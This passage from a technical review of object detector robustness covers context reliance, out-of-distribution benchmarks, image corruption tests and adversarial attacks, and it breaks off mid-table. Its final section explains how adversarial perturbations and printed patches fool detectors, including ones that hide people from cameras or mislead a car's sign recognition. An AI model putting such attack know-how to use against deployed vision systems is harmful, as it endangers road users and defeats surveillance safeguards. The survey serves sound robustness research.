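Two further tests by Lau and colleagues suggest that detectors barely use an object's surroundings. The first, integrated gradients, estimates how much each pixel contributes to an output by fading the image in from a blank one and adding up the pixel's effect along the way. Across 1,000 random images, more than half of the total contribution to EfficientDet-D4's category score came from inside the bounding box for most categories. In one example, the detector labelled a ceiling fan an airplane because of its blades, and the lamps in the middle and the indoor setting had little influence.

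In the second test, Lau and colleagues used Mask R-CNN to outline its most confident detection in each photograph, then cut out that object and placed it against six new backgrounds: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain and sky. The object's probability changed little on average. They conclude that a detector could have used the underwater background to reject the "airplane", but did not.

These results seem to contradict experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which pasting an elephant into a living room made detectors relabel or miss other objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues also found that new backgrounds roughly doubled or tripled the number of missed objects. Differences in test design can explain most of the conflict.

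Most importantly, Lau and colleagues tested only the most confident detection in each image. Softmax makes such detections look stable. Suppose there are two categories and the right one leads by 5 in raw score, which gives it a probability of 0.99. If a new background reduces the lead by 2, the probability is still 0.95. If the lead is only 1, the same reduction lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 and changes the label. Zlotnikov and colleagues counted an object as missed when its confidence fell below 0.25, which is much more likely to happen to objects that started near that threshold.

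An average also hides rare failures. If a detector completely lost one object in twenty and its other detections did not change, the average change in probability would be at most 0.05. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead counted every position where other detections changed noticeably, so their results included rare failures.

The two studies also changed different things. Lau and colleagues removed every neighbouring object and used scenes in which Mask R-CNN detected almost nothing. The elephant test added a large new object, often in front of others. Surroundings therefore seem to matter little when an object is whole and clearly visible and the detector already identifies it with confidence, but much more when the object is partly hidden or the detector is unsure. Repeating the background test on low-confidence detections would check this directly.

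### How researchers test for unknown objects

Out-of-distribution detection might catch mistakes that a detector's confidence scores don't reveal. It gives each predicted box a second score for how well the box fits the known categories, and a system can reject boxes that fit badly. Researchers usually report AUROC and FPR95, the share of unknown objects that still pass as known when the threshold is set to accept 95 percent of known objects.

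Most of them use the same benchmark, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022 with a method called VOS. The detector learns from PASCAL VOC or BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. It then processes COCO and OpenImages photographs that supposedly contain none of the categories it learned, so every box it reports there counts as an unknown object. Two studies in 2025 found serious faults in this design.

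Wu and colleagues searched the OpenImages part with a detector that covers more than 500 categories and found known objects in 104 of 1,852 images. Those objects made up about 13 percent of the tested detectors' detections. Because the benchmark treats every object in these images as unknown, a filter lost points for correctly accepting a car. Removing the images lowered FPR95 by 9.9 points for PASCAL VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K. Conversely, about 9 percent of the PASCAL VOC test images and 17 percent of the BDD100K test images contained unknown objects, including camels and penguins. This distorts the threshold because the benchmark treats every box in the test images as known. These counts are estimates, since they rely on another detector.

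The scores also leave out objects that the detector doesn't report. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found that Faster R-CNN reported nothing in up to 59 percent of the images in one part of the benchmark. If a detector overlooks a camel and labels some other region a car, rejecting the "car" gets a perfect score.

Montoya and colleagues removed the known objects by hand and sorted the remaining images by how closely their contents resembled the training categories. They measured what percentage of the labelled unknown objects each method found and flagged as unknown. The average was about 14 percent for similar objects, such as foxes for a detector that had learned dogs. For the least similar objects, it was 3 to 9 percent, depending on the type of method. Similar objects were easier to find but also more likely to be mistaken for known ones. AUROC and FPR95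 showed no clear difference between the groups. Lowering the operating threshold would produce more boxes and might find more unknown objects.

A third weakness is that known and unknown objects come from different collections, so a method can score well by recognising the style of the photographs. *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* (2023) took both kinds of object from COCO, and VOS was no longer the best of the methods it had previously been compared with. Lee and colleagues checked their own method by scoring boxes that contained no object, where AUROC should be 50. AUROC was within 6 points of 50 for three of the four pairs of collections, but it was 73.5 for PASCAL VOC against OpenImages.

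### Filters and retraining in 2025 and 2026

Lee and colleagues' method, PLUM, needs no extra training. It averages the backbone features inside a box, measures their distance from the typical features of each known category, and keeps the smallest distance. It then ranks the box only against known objects that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. The giraffe that was labeled a "horse" with 0.96 confidence ranked in the lowest 0.2 percent.

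Small or cut-off objects have unusual features even when they belong to a known category, so it helps to compare boxes only with others of similar size. Doing so raised average AUROC from 74.2 to 91.8 on PASCAL VOC. The full method scored 91.5 with COCO as the source of unknown objects, but 44 percent of those objects, including a zebra that closely resembled a horse, still passed as known at the usual threshold.

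*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) checks each detection with a second model, SAM 3. This successor to the outlining program SAM finds whatever matches a text phrase. If the detector reports a cow, SAM 3 searches the image for "cow", and the method accepts the box only if SAM 3 finds one in roughly the same place. When the "cow" is really an elephant, SAM 3 usually finds nothing. With PASCAL VOC and COCO, the method reached an AUROC of 97.5 and accepted only 6.6 percent of unknown objects. The best earlier method that needed no training for the task reached 92.3 and accepted 25.4 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with PLUM's, because the detectors and the sets of images differed.

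The method scored even higher on the benchmark, with an AUROC of 98.1, when it ignored location and accepted a "cow" if SAM 3 found one anywhere in the image. This works only because the benchmark never puts known and unknown objects in the same photograph. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on COCO validation images, which contain both. On these images, requiring the boxes to overlap worked better, with an AUROC of 94.1 against about 92. It let through 16 percent of unknown objects, compared with 51 percent for the earlier method.

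SAM 3 makes mistakes too, such as confirming that a pineapple was a potted plant. Models that search for a text phrase can also report objects that are not there. But SAM 3 rarely rejected a correct detection. The threshold discarded 5 percent of detections in the PASCAL VOC images, and nearly all of these were detector errors, such as a wrong category or a box with no object in it. The check takes about a tenth of a second per image on a data-centre graphics card, which is slow compared with detectors that need a few milliseconds.

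Wu and colleagues retrained the detector itself, YOLOv10, with about 2,000 extra photographs of things that resemble the known categories, and treated those things as background. The table shows how many objects each version reported in 1,000 photographs with no known objects. The filter compares a box's features with those of its nearest known examples.

| Training data and test photographs | Original | With filter | Retrained | Retrained, with filter |
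|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, similar objects | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| PASCAL VOC, dissimilar objects | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |
| BDD100K, similar objects | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| BDD100K, dissimilar objects | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |

For BDD100K, retraining and the filter together removed 91 percent of the false reports, and retraining lowered mAP on known objects by only about one point. However, the retrained detector reports nothing for unknown objects rather than recognising them. This is an improvement when it would otherwise report a shark as an airplane, but not when the object is lying in the road. Filters are also limited because they can examine only the boxes a detector outputs. In the experiments by Görnhardt and colleagues, the detector reported nothing in 37 to 76 percent of the images with unknown objects, so SAM 3 had no boxes to check in those images.

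Other researchers train detectors to report unknown objects as unknown. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) does this with street photographs in which an image generator has painted unfamiliar things over known objects. On a test of obstacles on the road, one of its models scored 90.2 for large objects and 47.4 for small ones. On a more varied test that includes animals, the same model scored 61.2 for large objects and 2.5 for small ones.

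## Noise, weather and drawn images

A detector can fail on a familiar object in its usual place because the image itself has changed. Noise, fog and heavy compression remove detail from a photograph, and sketches and tattoos leave most of it out. Researchers test the effect of lost detail by degrading COCO photographs, and the effect of artistic style by collecting new images of COCO's categories.

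### Fifteen ways to damage a photograph

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, built a test called COCO-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to COCO's validation photographs. They adapted the corruptions from an earlier test for image classifiers. There are four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which are different patterns of random speckle.
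- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions, all with the original labels. Developers are not supposed to train on any of these corruptions, because the test should measure how well a detector handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

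Two numbers summarise the results. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average score over all corruptions c and severities s:

mPC = (1/15) Σ over c of [(1/5) Σ over s of P(c, s)]

Here P(c, s) is the detector's ordinary score, which for COCO is mAP, on photographs with that corruption at that severity. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

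rPC = mPC ÷ P(clean)

Faster R-CNN scored 36.3 on the clean COCO photographs and averaged 18.2 on the damaged ones, keeping 50.2 percent of its score. It kept 60.4 percent on PASCAL VOC, which has simpler pictures, but only 33.4 percent on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with many small objects, where its score fell from 36.4 to 12.2.

The table shows results for several detectors on COCO. ResNeXt-101 is a larger and stronger backbone than ResNet-50.

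| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | Share kept (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |

Giving Faster R-CNN a larger backbone raised its score by 5.0 points on clean photographs and 5.2 on corrupted ones. Cascade Mask R-CNN, which keeps the smaller backbone but has more elaborate later stages, gained almost as much on clean photographs but only 2.5 points on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that later stages can't recover information the backbone has lost. The larger backbones had less of an advantage on blurred images. Hybrid Task Cascade did best, but it combined a stronger backbone, better later stages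 and extra training data, so its result doesn't show which of these helped.

### Training on stylised photographs

If detectors rely too much on local texture, training them on images with misleading texture might make them more robust. Michaelis and colleagues used a style-transfer network to repaint each training photograph with the texture of a randomly chosen painting. A repainted dog has brushstrokes instead of fur but keeps its position and label. They then trained Faster R-CNN on the original photographs, the stylised ones, or both.

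| Training images | COCO, clean | COCO, corrupted | Share kept | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Training on both original and stylised images raised the score on corrupted photographs by 12 percent on COCO and 41 percent on Cityscapes. It lowered the score on clean photographs by 1.7 points on COCO and by almost nothing on Cityscapes. On COCO, detectors trained only on stylised images kept the highest share of their clean score when tested on corrupted photographs, but had the lowest score on those photographs because their clean score fell so far. The share kept is therefore misleading without the absolute score.

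Most of the benefit comes from training the detector itself on the stylised images. When only the backbone's pre-training included them, a slightly older version of Faster R-CNN improved its score on corrupted COCO from 15.5 to 16.0.

### From simulated damage to real weather

COCO-C is useful to someone building a car only if results on simulated damage predict results in real conditions. Michaelis and colleagues checked this with BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. A Faster R-CNN model trained on clear-weather images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The rain result means little, because many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road. A model trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

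They also used Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to the Cityscapes images. The standard model's score fell from 36.4 to 30.2 in thin fog, 25.1 in thicker fog and 18.7 in the thickest.

Adding stylised images to the training set improved the results in all these conditions. The score in the thickest fog rose from 18.7 to 26.2, a much larger gain than in real snow (23.6 to 24.2) or at night (21.5 to 22.5). Michaelis and colleagues infer that robustness to synthetic damage is connected to robustness to natural conditions. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one detector trained in different ways and the only large gain was in simulated fog. Comparing many detectors would show whether COCO-C ranks them in the same order as real bad weather does.

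The five severity levels are also hard to interpret. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much each level changes COCO photographs and found that level 3 of one corruption can be far stronger than level 3 of another. Even within one corruption, a higher level does not always change the image more. On LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, elastic distortion scored 0.51 at level 2, 0.21 at level 3 and 0.40 at level 5. COCO-C's average gives all these levels equal weight.

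Elastic distortion can also cause a correctly predicted box to count as an error, because it shifts objects in the image without moving their labelled boxes.

The amount of pixel change is also a poor guide to how much a detector's performance drops. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog and brightness alter pixel values across the whole image but leave local structure intact, so detectors still perform fairly well. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but reduces performance much more.

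Becker and colleagues also simulated 16 camera and system faults, which caused abrupt failures, unlike the gradual decline that noise or blur usually causes. The researchers warn that a detector that withstands computer-generated Gaussian blur may still fail when the camera moves or is out of focus.

### Newer detectors on damaged images

Recent detectors keep somewhat more of their scores than Faster R-CNN, but the losses are still large. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that YOLOv8s fell from 46.1 on COCO to 25.5 on COCO-C, keeping 55 percent of its score. YOLOv5s kept 50 percent and Faster R-CNN 47 percent. The paper's proposed training method raised YOLOv8s's score on COCO-C to 27.0 but lowered its score on COCO to 45.0, a trade-off much like the one with stylised images.

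In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested three one-stage detectors (YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11) and one transformer detector (RT-DETR) on a mixture of corruptions. All four scored steadily lower as severity increased. A detector may return no detections for a badly degraded image, the same output it would give for an empty scene, so the researchers propose a separate warning based on image quality.

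Backbones designed to resist corruption don't eliminate the problem either. Theodoridis and colleagues gave Mask R-CNN such a backbone, and Gaussian noise at level 3 still caused many errors.

### Sketches, tattoos and cartoons

Software can add snow to a photograph of a dog, but it can't easily turn the photograph into a child's drawing. For the *COCO-O* test set, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore collected existing images from the web. They followed COCO's method of searching for combinations of objects, with queries such as "cartoon + dog + car". The test set has 6,782 images and 26,624 labelled objects, all from COCO's 80 categories.

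The table lists the six groups of images roughly in order of how much detail the objects keep. The "handmade" group includes origami, toys and sculptures. PVTv2 is a transformer backbone, used here instead of Faster R-CNN's usual ResNet-50.

| Test images | Number of images | Faster R-CNN | DETR | Faster R-CNN with PVTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5,000 | 37.4 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| Bad weather | 961 | 25.1 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
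| Paintings | 954 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 35.9 |
| Handmade | 961 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 24.0 |
| Cartoons | 1,996 | 13.9 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| Tattoos | 918 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 13.0 |
| Sketches | 992 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| Average of the six groups | | 16.4 | 17.1 | 24.9 |

Mao and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN lost an average of 55.7 percent of its COCO score on COCO-O. It lost about a third in bad weather and about three quarters on sketches. They report a nearly as large loss of 49.8 percent on COCO-C, although its images are much closer to COCO's by a standard measure of the distance between image collections.

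Some of these losses matter less than others. In COCO-O, a tattoo of a cat counts as a cat, whereas Bolya and colleagues treated a sculpture of a cat in COCO as ambiguous. A photo search engine should probably find the tattoo, but a car should not brake for a cartoon child on the side of a bus. The bad-weather images don't have this problem because the objects in them are real.

COCO-O also can't show which change caused a miss. Its creators deliberately kept images with unusual poses, partly hidden objects and poor lighting. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detectors with almost identical relative losses on COCO-O, between 49.6 and 50.8 percent, responded very differently when only an object's context changed. The number of missed objects rose by 24 percent for the least affected detector and 72 percent for the most affected.

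### Does a better COCO score bring robustness?

A detector with a high COCO score will usually have a higher COCO-O score too, so comparing raw scores doesn't show whether it is unusually robust. Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 older detectors and found a slope of 0.45. They define effective robustness as the distance above or below that trend:

effective robustness = COCO-O score − 0.45 × COCO score

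DETR scored 42.0 on COCO, so the trend predicts a COCO-O score of 0.45 × 42.0 = 18.9. It scored 17.1, so its effective robustness is −1.8. EVA, a very large pre-trained model, scored 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O. This is twice the 28.9 that the trend predicts, so its effective robustness is 28.9.

A detector on the trend scores 45 percent as high on COCO-O as on COCO, whatever its COCO score. If its COCO score rises from 40 to 60, its expected COCO-O score rises from 18 to 27, and the gap grows from 22 points to 33. Progress on COCO therefore improves results on unusual images, but by less than half a point for each point gained.

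Individual improvements can differ greatly from that average. Replacing Faster R-CNN's backbone with PVTv2 added 8.2 points on COCO and 8.5 on COCO-O. NAS-FPN, a different way of combining features between the backbone and the later stages, raised the COCO score from 37.4 to 38.0 but lowered the COCO-O score from 16.4 to 15.1. Longer training improved COCO scores but not effective robustness, which Mao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to COCO.

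DETR's weak result is harder to explain, because classifiers built on transformers are often more robust than older ones. Mao and colleagues suspect that DETR's learned object queries, or its one-to-one pairing of queries with objects, fit the training photographs too closely, but they did not test either explanation. Transformers in general are unlikely to be the cause, because PVTv2 is also a transformer and did well as a backbone.

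Stylised training also raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score, from 16.4 to 20.4, while lowering its COCO score from 37.4 to 36.1, so effective robustness rose from −0.4 to 4.1. Part of this gain may come from familiarity, because the stylised images take their textures from paintings and COCO-O contains paintings.

*Reparameterizing Your Object Detectors for Weight Space Programming* (Wang, 2026), a paper about editing trained detectors, lists more recent COCO and COCO-O scores for the unedited versions. ECDet is a transformer detector trained partly to imitate another model. The last column applies the formula above to Wang's figures.

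| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 (N) | 40.1 | 18.4 | 0.4 |
| YOLO26 (X) | 56.9 | 32.7 | 7.1 |
| RF-DETR (N) | 48.4 | 30.1 | 8.3 |
| RF-DETR (L) | 56.5 | 32.6 | 7.1 |
| ECDet (S) | 51.7 | 30.1 | 6.8 |
| ECDet (L) | 57.0 | 43.8 | 18.1 |

The largest YOLO26 model, RF-DETR (L) and ECDet (L) are within half a point of each other on COCO, but ECDet leads by 11 points on COCO-O. Larger models also improve by different amounts on the two benchmarks. The largest RF-DETR in the table scores 8.1 points higher than the smallest on COCO but only 2.5 points higher on COCO-O, while ECDet (L) scores 5.3 points higher than ECDet (S) on COCO and 13.7 points higher on COCO-O.

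All these detectors are above the trend, which suggests progress since DETR and Faster R-CNN. How far above is less certain for the strongest models, because the trend line is based on older detectors with lower COCO scores. A large difference in COCO score is therefore a rough guide to which of two detectors is more robust, but a one-point difference is almost useless.

### What large pre-trained models have already seen

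The models that scored highest on COCO-O in 2023 were trained with a great deal of extra data. GLIP-L, an open-vocabulary detector trained on images with text, scored 51.4 on COCO and 48.0 on COCO-O, a drop of only 7 percent. The best detector without extra data, a version of ViTDet, had an effective robustness of 7.9, too low for the top ten.

Mao and colleagues caution that the large models may have been trained on similar images, since web-scale collections contain plenty of cartoons and sketches. A high COCO-O score is still useful to someone who wants to find cartoon dogs, but it may be weak evidence that the model will cope with conditions nobody anticipated.

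*DINOv3* reports that its detector was only narrowly ahead of its competitors on COCO but had a pronounced lead on COCO-O. The advantage likely comes from the backbone, which was kept frozen while the detector was trained. The result doesn't show whether the backbone had learned something general or had simply seen many drawings.

Adding more ordinary photographs has a smaller effect. When Mao and colleagues pre-trained Faster R-CNN's backbone on a larger version of ImageNet, effective robustness rose from −0.4 to 1.2. Pre-training the whole detector on Objects365 added 4.7 points on COCO but raised effective robustness only to 0.3. Wang's figures for ECDet (L) are similar. With Objects365, it scores 59.0 on COCO and 45.2 on COCO-O, and its effective robustness rises by only about half a point.

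### Open-vocabulary detectors under pixelation

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors on images with several kinds of damage, including motion blur, air turbulence and pixelation. These detectors learn from very large collections of images and text, so they might be expected to withstand poor image quality better than other detectors. The researchers measured robustness as the share of a detector's score on clean images that it keeps on damaged ones, the same ratio as rPC.

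The pixelation test shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 2 to the power s, where s is the severity, and then enlarges the image to its original size. At severity 3, an object 96 pixels wide is reduced to 12 pixels, and one 32 pixels wide is reduced to 4. Enlarging the image doesn't restore the lost detail.

| Detector | Type of backbone | COCO | Pixelated COCO | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
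| YOLO-World-v2-L | Convolutional | 45.4 | 10.1 | 22% |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T transformer | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L transformer | 51.2 | 34.2 | 67% |
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet (convolutional) | 55.0 | 28.4 | 52% |
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L transformer | 60.4 | 41.9 | 69% |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02 transformer | 62.0 | 52.8 | 85% |

YOLO-World and GLIP-T differ by about a point on clean photographs but by 16 points on pixelated ones. The three GLEE models, shown after the second of their three training stages, share an overall design and training but have different backbones, and they kept between 52 and 85 percent of their scores. GLIP-L and GLEE-Plus are different detectors with the same type of backbone, and they kept nearly the same share. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the backbone largely determines robustness.

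They also conclude that size matters little once a backbone is large enough, because EVA-02 and the smaller Swin-L were about equally robust to turbulence and motion blur. That conclusion doesn't hold for pixelation, under which GLEE-Pro kept 16 percentage points more than GLEE-Plus.

Pathak and colleagues compared the features of clean and pixelated images at successive layers to find where the damage takes effect. They plotted the features on two-dimensional maps that place similar features close together. In the early layers, clean and pixelated images formed separate clusters, which they call feature collapse. The clusters overlapped more in deeper layers. There was little change in the component directly after the backbone, but the overlap grew in the fusion stage, where the detector combines features from different scales with the text. Backbones of similar depth showed similar patterns.

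Such maps are only suggestive, because they discard most of the information in the features and two clusters can overlap on the map even if the detector can still tell them apart. Pathak and colleagues therefore also tried to improve robustness by changing the backbone alone. They kept GLIP-T's existing weights fixed, added small trainable parts to its backbone and trained these on BDD100K driving scenes. The additions had 2.4 million parameters, compared with 232 million in the whole detector.

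| Version of GLIP-T | Foggy Cityscapes | DAWN (driving in bad weather) | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 33.8 | 46.6 |
| Whole detector retrained | 26.9 | 36.0 | 3.0 |
| Small additions to the backbone | 28.2 | 36.1 | 33.4 |

The small additions worked slightly better than retraining everything, and they preserved much more of the detector's ability on COCO. This is evidence that the backbone is a good place to intervene. It is weaker evidence about robustness, since training on street scenes should improve detection there in any weather.

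In a test on captioned photographs, the researchers rewrote the captions to mention low resolution. The new captions couldn't restore the missing pixels, and GLIP's robustness stayed about the same.

### Backbone or training data?

Pathak and colleagues found a weak link between robustness and the amount of pre-training data. On COCO, the correlation was 0.35 for pixelation, 0.41 for turbulence and 0.42 for motion blur. Robustness correlated more strongly with overall model size, at 0.68 to 0.78. Four versions of the detector MM-Grounding-DINO-T, trained on different combinations of data, kept between 58 and 61 percent of their scores under pixelation.

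This seems to conflict with Mao and colleagues' view that recent gains in robustness may come mostly from more data. One likely reason is that the tests pose different problems. A clean sketch contains enough information to identify a dog, and a model that has seen many sketches can learn to use it. Pixelation destroys information, and more sharp photographs teach a model little about coping without it. The content of the extra images may therefore matter more than their number.

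The comparisons also differ in what they hold constant. In Mao and colleagues' ranking of leading detectors, the models with the most data often had the largest backbones too, so the ranking can't separate the two effects. Backbones are also pretrained, so some of what Pathak and colleagues attribute to the backbone may be an effect of data. When Mao and colleagues changed one part of Faster R-CNN at a time, a better backbone improved effective robustness more than extra data did, which is consistent with *Robust Onion*.

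### A test collection that flatters detectors

Robustness figures also depend heavily on the test images. Pathak and colleagues repeated the pixelation test on ODinW-13, a set of 13 smaller collections that researchers often use to evaluate open-vocabulary detectors. At severity 4, detectors kept about 60 percent of their scores, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO or LVIS.

The main reason appears to be that ODinW-13 contains large objects that are often alone in the picture. Only about 10 percent of its objects are very small (up to 32 by 32 pixels), compared with 42 percent in COCO and 58 percent in LVIS. About half of its images contain a single object, compared with 12 percent in COCO. Within COCO, detectors were very robust on images with one or two objects and became less robust as the number rose above three. Overlap between objects made almost no difference.

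The list of categories had little effect on robustness, since detectors were about equally robust on COCO and on LVIS, which labels the same photographs with many more categories. How often a category appeared was also unrelated to how much pixelation reduced detection of its objects. Stop signs, parking meters and toilets were among the easiest COCO objects to detect in pixelated images, perhaps because they tend to be large or to appear alone.

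## Inputs designed to deceive a detector

Faster R-CNN kept about half of its COCO score on photographs damaged by noise, blur, weather effects and compression. Much smaller changes can do far more harm if someone designs them to make the detector fail. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) altered COCO photographs too slightly for people to notice, and one strong detector's score fell from 56.8 to 1.44. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

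### Searching for a harmful change

In training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce its error on labelled images. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the error. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise L(x + δ, θ, y), with |δ(i)| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

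Here x is the image, y its correct labels, θ the detector's weights, L the error and δ the change to the image. The budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 lets each value change by about 3 percent of the range. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer maximises the error on the correct labels minus the error on the desired ones.

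For a classifier, L measures how wrong one label is. A detector's error usually has three parts, and an attack can target any of them: the category, the position of the box, and whether the box contains an object.

Several candidate boxes often fit the same object, so an attack that hides a person must push every well-placed "person" box below the operating threshold. If it suppresses only the best box, NMS keeps the next best. An attack that invents a person only has to raise one box above the threshold. Some attacks target NMS itself and fill the output with false detections. One of these, PhantomSponges, also slows the detector by giving NMS too many boxes to process.

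Other attacks change the label a detector assigns. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that, with YOLO models, a printed pattern changed the top detection from a bicycle (confidence 0.95) to a motorbike (0.36), and a digital one changed a boat detection (0.91) to a cat (0.92).

An adversarial patch is a pattern that changes one area of the scene as much as necessary to deceive the detector, and it is usually visible. An attacker can print a patch and put it in front of the camera, but it has to work at different distances, angles and light levels. A whole-image perturbation makes a small change to every pixel, and the attacker usually needs access to the digital image before the detector processes it.

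In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's design and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't, so they often compute the change to the input on a detector they have and rely on it also fooling the target.

### Early patches on people and road signs

*PADetBench* (2024), a comparison of physical attacks, traces them to work by Kurakin and colleagues, whose altered images still misled a vision system when photographed with a phone. Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017, and researchers soon applied the idea to detectors. The ShapeShifter attack produced altered stop signs that detectors mislabelled, and in 2019 Thys and colleagues designed patches to hide people from surveillance cameras. Others printed patterns on T-shirts and other clothing.

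One early patch caused a detector to miss objects that the patch did not touch. It exploited the detector's use of an object's surroundings. The elephant pasted into images in the experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues had a similar effect, although it was not designed to deceive the detector.

Most of this work used YOLO models or Faster R-CNN, which researchers could run themselves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) instead tested a car's built-in sign recognition. The study's altered speed-limit signs consistently misled the system in real driving conditions. The researchers describe this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

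### Comparing attacks under the same conditions

Winter and colleagues found that published results were almost impossible to compare, because researchers had used different photographs, detectors and definitions of success. One attack, EBAD, was counted as successful if a box with the desired wrong label had an IoU above 0.3 with the object. For another attack, the threshold was 0.5. Researchers also defined the budget, the limit on how much an attack may change pixel values, in different ways. In EBAD it limits the total change, while in an attack called CAA it limits only the change at each step of the search. The OSFD attack had a nominal budget of 5 but changed pixel values by up to 7.

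The maximum pixel change is also a poor predictor of how different an image looks to people. OSFD had the smallest maximum change in the comparison, but it scored 0.19 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. EBAD with a budget of 10 had a lower LPIPS score of 0.11.

Winter and colleagues tested four attacks under the same conditions, using photographs from PASCAL VOC and detectors trained on COCO. CAA and EBAD change the labels a detector gives to objects, PhantomSponges makes it report objects that aren't there, and OSFD disrupts its features without aiming for a particular mistake. The researchers left out patches, whose visibility depends on other factors, such as size and how well they fit the scene.

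Two measures supplement mAP. AP-loc merges all categories into one, so a dog labelled "cat" still counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of labelled objects whose most confident well-placed box has the right category. The EBAD attack lowered YOLOv3's CSR by 51.0 percent but its AP-loc by only 19.5 percent, as expected of an attack on predicted categories. The OSFD attack lowered CSR by 70.2 percent and AP-loc by 93.5 percent. CSR also falls when an object has no well-placed box, so it doesn't measure classification alone.

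The table shows what percentage of its clean mAP each detector lost at an IoU threshold of 0.50. CAA and EBAD had a budget of 30. Winter and colleagues computed CAA on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, and EBAD and PhantomSponges on YOLOv3. DINO is a DETR-type detector, unrelated to the DINOv3 backbone.

| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD, from YOLOv3 | OSFD, from Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
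|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (DarkNet) | 75.8 | 92.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 67.3% | 16.0% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 90.7% | 89.8% | 17.2% |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 18.4% |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 99.4% | 10.9% |
| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 76.1% | 19.1% |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 40.2% | 2.3% |

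Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer detectors. The table supports this for DINO, but not for transformer detectors in general. OSFD hurt DETR, also a transformer detector, about as much as it hurt Faster R-CNN. YOLOX is convolutional, yet it resisted the two mislabelling attacks slightly better than Mask R-CNN did with a transformer backbone. DINO lost most when the attack was crafted on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is from the same Swin family as DINO's, so attacks probably transfer better between similar networks.

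DINO's good results also don't mean that it can withstand an attack designed for it. Its score fell from 56.8 to 1.44 in the experiment by Jayasundara and colleagues, who computed their changes on DINO itself with a budget of 8. The strongest earlier attack had left it at 7.3. DETR fell from 42.1 to 0.97. Anyone who uses a published detector unchanged gives attackers the access this attack requires.

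Some white-box attacks are fragile. Winter and colleagues used one called AFOG to lower DETR's mAP to 13.2, but the score recovered to 66.6 when they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training teaches a detector to give the right answer on attacked images. Winter and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on photographs altered by different attacks and tested each version against several of the attacks. The table gives mAP, with a budget of 30 for CAA and 50 for EBAD.

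| Retrained on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
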